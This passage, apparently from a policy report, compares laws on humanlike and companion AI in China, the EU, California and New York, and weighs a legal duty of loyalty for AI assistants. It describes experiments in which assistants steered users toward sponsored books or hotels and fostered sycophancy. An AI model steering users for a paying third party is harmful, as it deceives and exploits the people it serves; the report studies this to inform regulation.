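| China | Services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction | Tell users they are dealing with AI, remind them of the time every two hours, offer minors no virtual partners or relatives | 15 July 2026 |
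| California | Companion chatbots | Disclose AI if a reasonable person could think it human, remind known minors every three hours, have a protocol for suicidal users | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | AI companions | Disclose AI at the start and every three hours, have a protocol for suicidal users | 5 November 2025 |

The EU rule comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) confirmed the August date and announced guidance for companies. The Commission explains elsewhere that providers must build the disclosure into the system's design. The law firm William Fry notes that the guidelines interpret the exception for obvious cases narrowly.

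The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the delay did not change the duty to tell people about AI. Older generative systems got extra time, until 2 December, to add marks that let software detect AI-generated content. Companies that break the transparency rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026).

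China's interim measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services regulate behaviour as well as disclosure. They ban pandering to users to the point that users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 also prohibits psychologically manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. These provisions address sycophancy and steering more directly than any rule about pronouns does. They took effect in July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

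But the Chinese measures would not cover most of the assistants in the experiments described here. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education if these involve no continuing emotional interaction. A hotel-booking assistant that steered travellers would normally fall outside them. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation harms someone's life or health. China also does not aim to remove human-likeness altogether, since the measures encourage companionship services for older people.

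*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares the laws California and New York passed in 2025 with a draft of the Chinese measures. Xin argues that the American laws intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and otherwise let users decide what relationship they want with an AI, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. The contrast is useful but somewhat overstated, because California also requires special protections for minors.

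Brookings' *5 lessons from teachers on the risks of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) cites the rules in China, the EU and England to answer a common objection in the United States, that regulation would give competitors an advantage. If China restricts humanlike AI too, American companies have less reason to fear falling behind by accepting similar limits. This argument addresses competition, but it is not evidence that the rules protect children.

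### Telling users whose interests the assistant serves

A notice that says "You are talking to an AI" corrects the belief that a chatbot is a person but not the belief that it is loyal, because the notice would be equally true of an honest assistant and one that took money from the Miramar. People in the book experiment knew they were using a chatbot, and most of those who used the openly persuasive version still chose a sponsored book.

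Some laws address hidden payment. EU consumer law requires companies to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to identify advertisements and disclose any sponsorship. England's school standards go further. Under them, developers should not use biased wording to steer users toward paid options, or mix teaching with promotion.

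The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Persuading a traveller to pay €20 more for a hotel would probably not count as significant harm, even if an assistant did it to a million travellers.

Disclosing payment with a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. Users must still work out how far the payment has distorted the advice. An assistant would make that easier by saying "The Miramar pays us 15% if you book, and the Central pays nothing", but the traveller would still have only the assistant's description of the two hotels. For this reason, some legal scholars want to restrict the conflict of interest itself.

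### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, meaning they owe a duty of loyalty to the people they serve. They must put those people's interests first, avoid conflicts of interest and make no secret profit from the relationship. A client can agree to a conflict, but only after a full explanation.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin argued that online companies entrusted with people's data should have duties similar to, but weaker than, those of traditional fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers. For example, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain wrote that a mapping app should not call a route the best one because a restaurant chain along the way has paid. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues extended the idea to AI assistants. They consider an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize conflicts of interest,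 disclose those that remain and give priority to users' interests.

Under a strict version of this duty, a provider could not let hotels pay to influence a recommendation unless the traveller had understood and accepted the arrangement. The main advantage is that travellers would no longer have to detect the bias themselves, which the steering experiments suggest they can rarely do. The provider would have to avoid the bias or face a legal claim.

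Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when users do not. Defenders can reply that directors must obey the law even when it costs money, so a statute could settle which duty comes first. Khan and Pozen's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company that depends on targeted advertising has a conflict of interest central to its business. A duty that allowed such advertising might mean little, while one that banned it could end many free services. For assistants, a compromise may be to allow ads next to an answer but not let payment influence the answer, as OpenAI has promised for ChatGPT.

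It is also unclear which assistants should owe the duty. Shoppers don't expect a bookshop salesperson to recommend a rival's books, and a hotel chain's own assistant is in a similar position. A narrower duty could apply only to assistants that present themselves as acting for the user. First-person design might then matter legally, because a court could treat "I think you'll sleep better there" as an invitation to trust the assistant's motives.

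Loyalty to a user's interests differs from obedience to the user's wishes. A duty of loyalty would encourage sycophancy if it rewarded agreement, and could become paternalistic if it let the provider decide what was good for people. Lawyers face this problem too, but they can ask questions, and they usually have far fewer clients than an assistant has users. An assistant's loyalty also needs limits, because a user may want help deceiving someone else.

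Enforcement would be difficult because a steered conversation can look like sincere advice. Regulators could repeat the same request many times with different sponsors, as Wu and colleagues did with flights. They would have to check the model's recommendations, not just the provider's instructions to it, because telling a model to put the customer first sometimes backfired in those tests.

A legal duty of loyalty could even create some overtrust, because people who heard about it might check assistants' answers less. A perfectly loyal assistant can still be wrong about which hotel is quiet.
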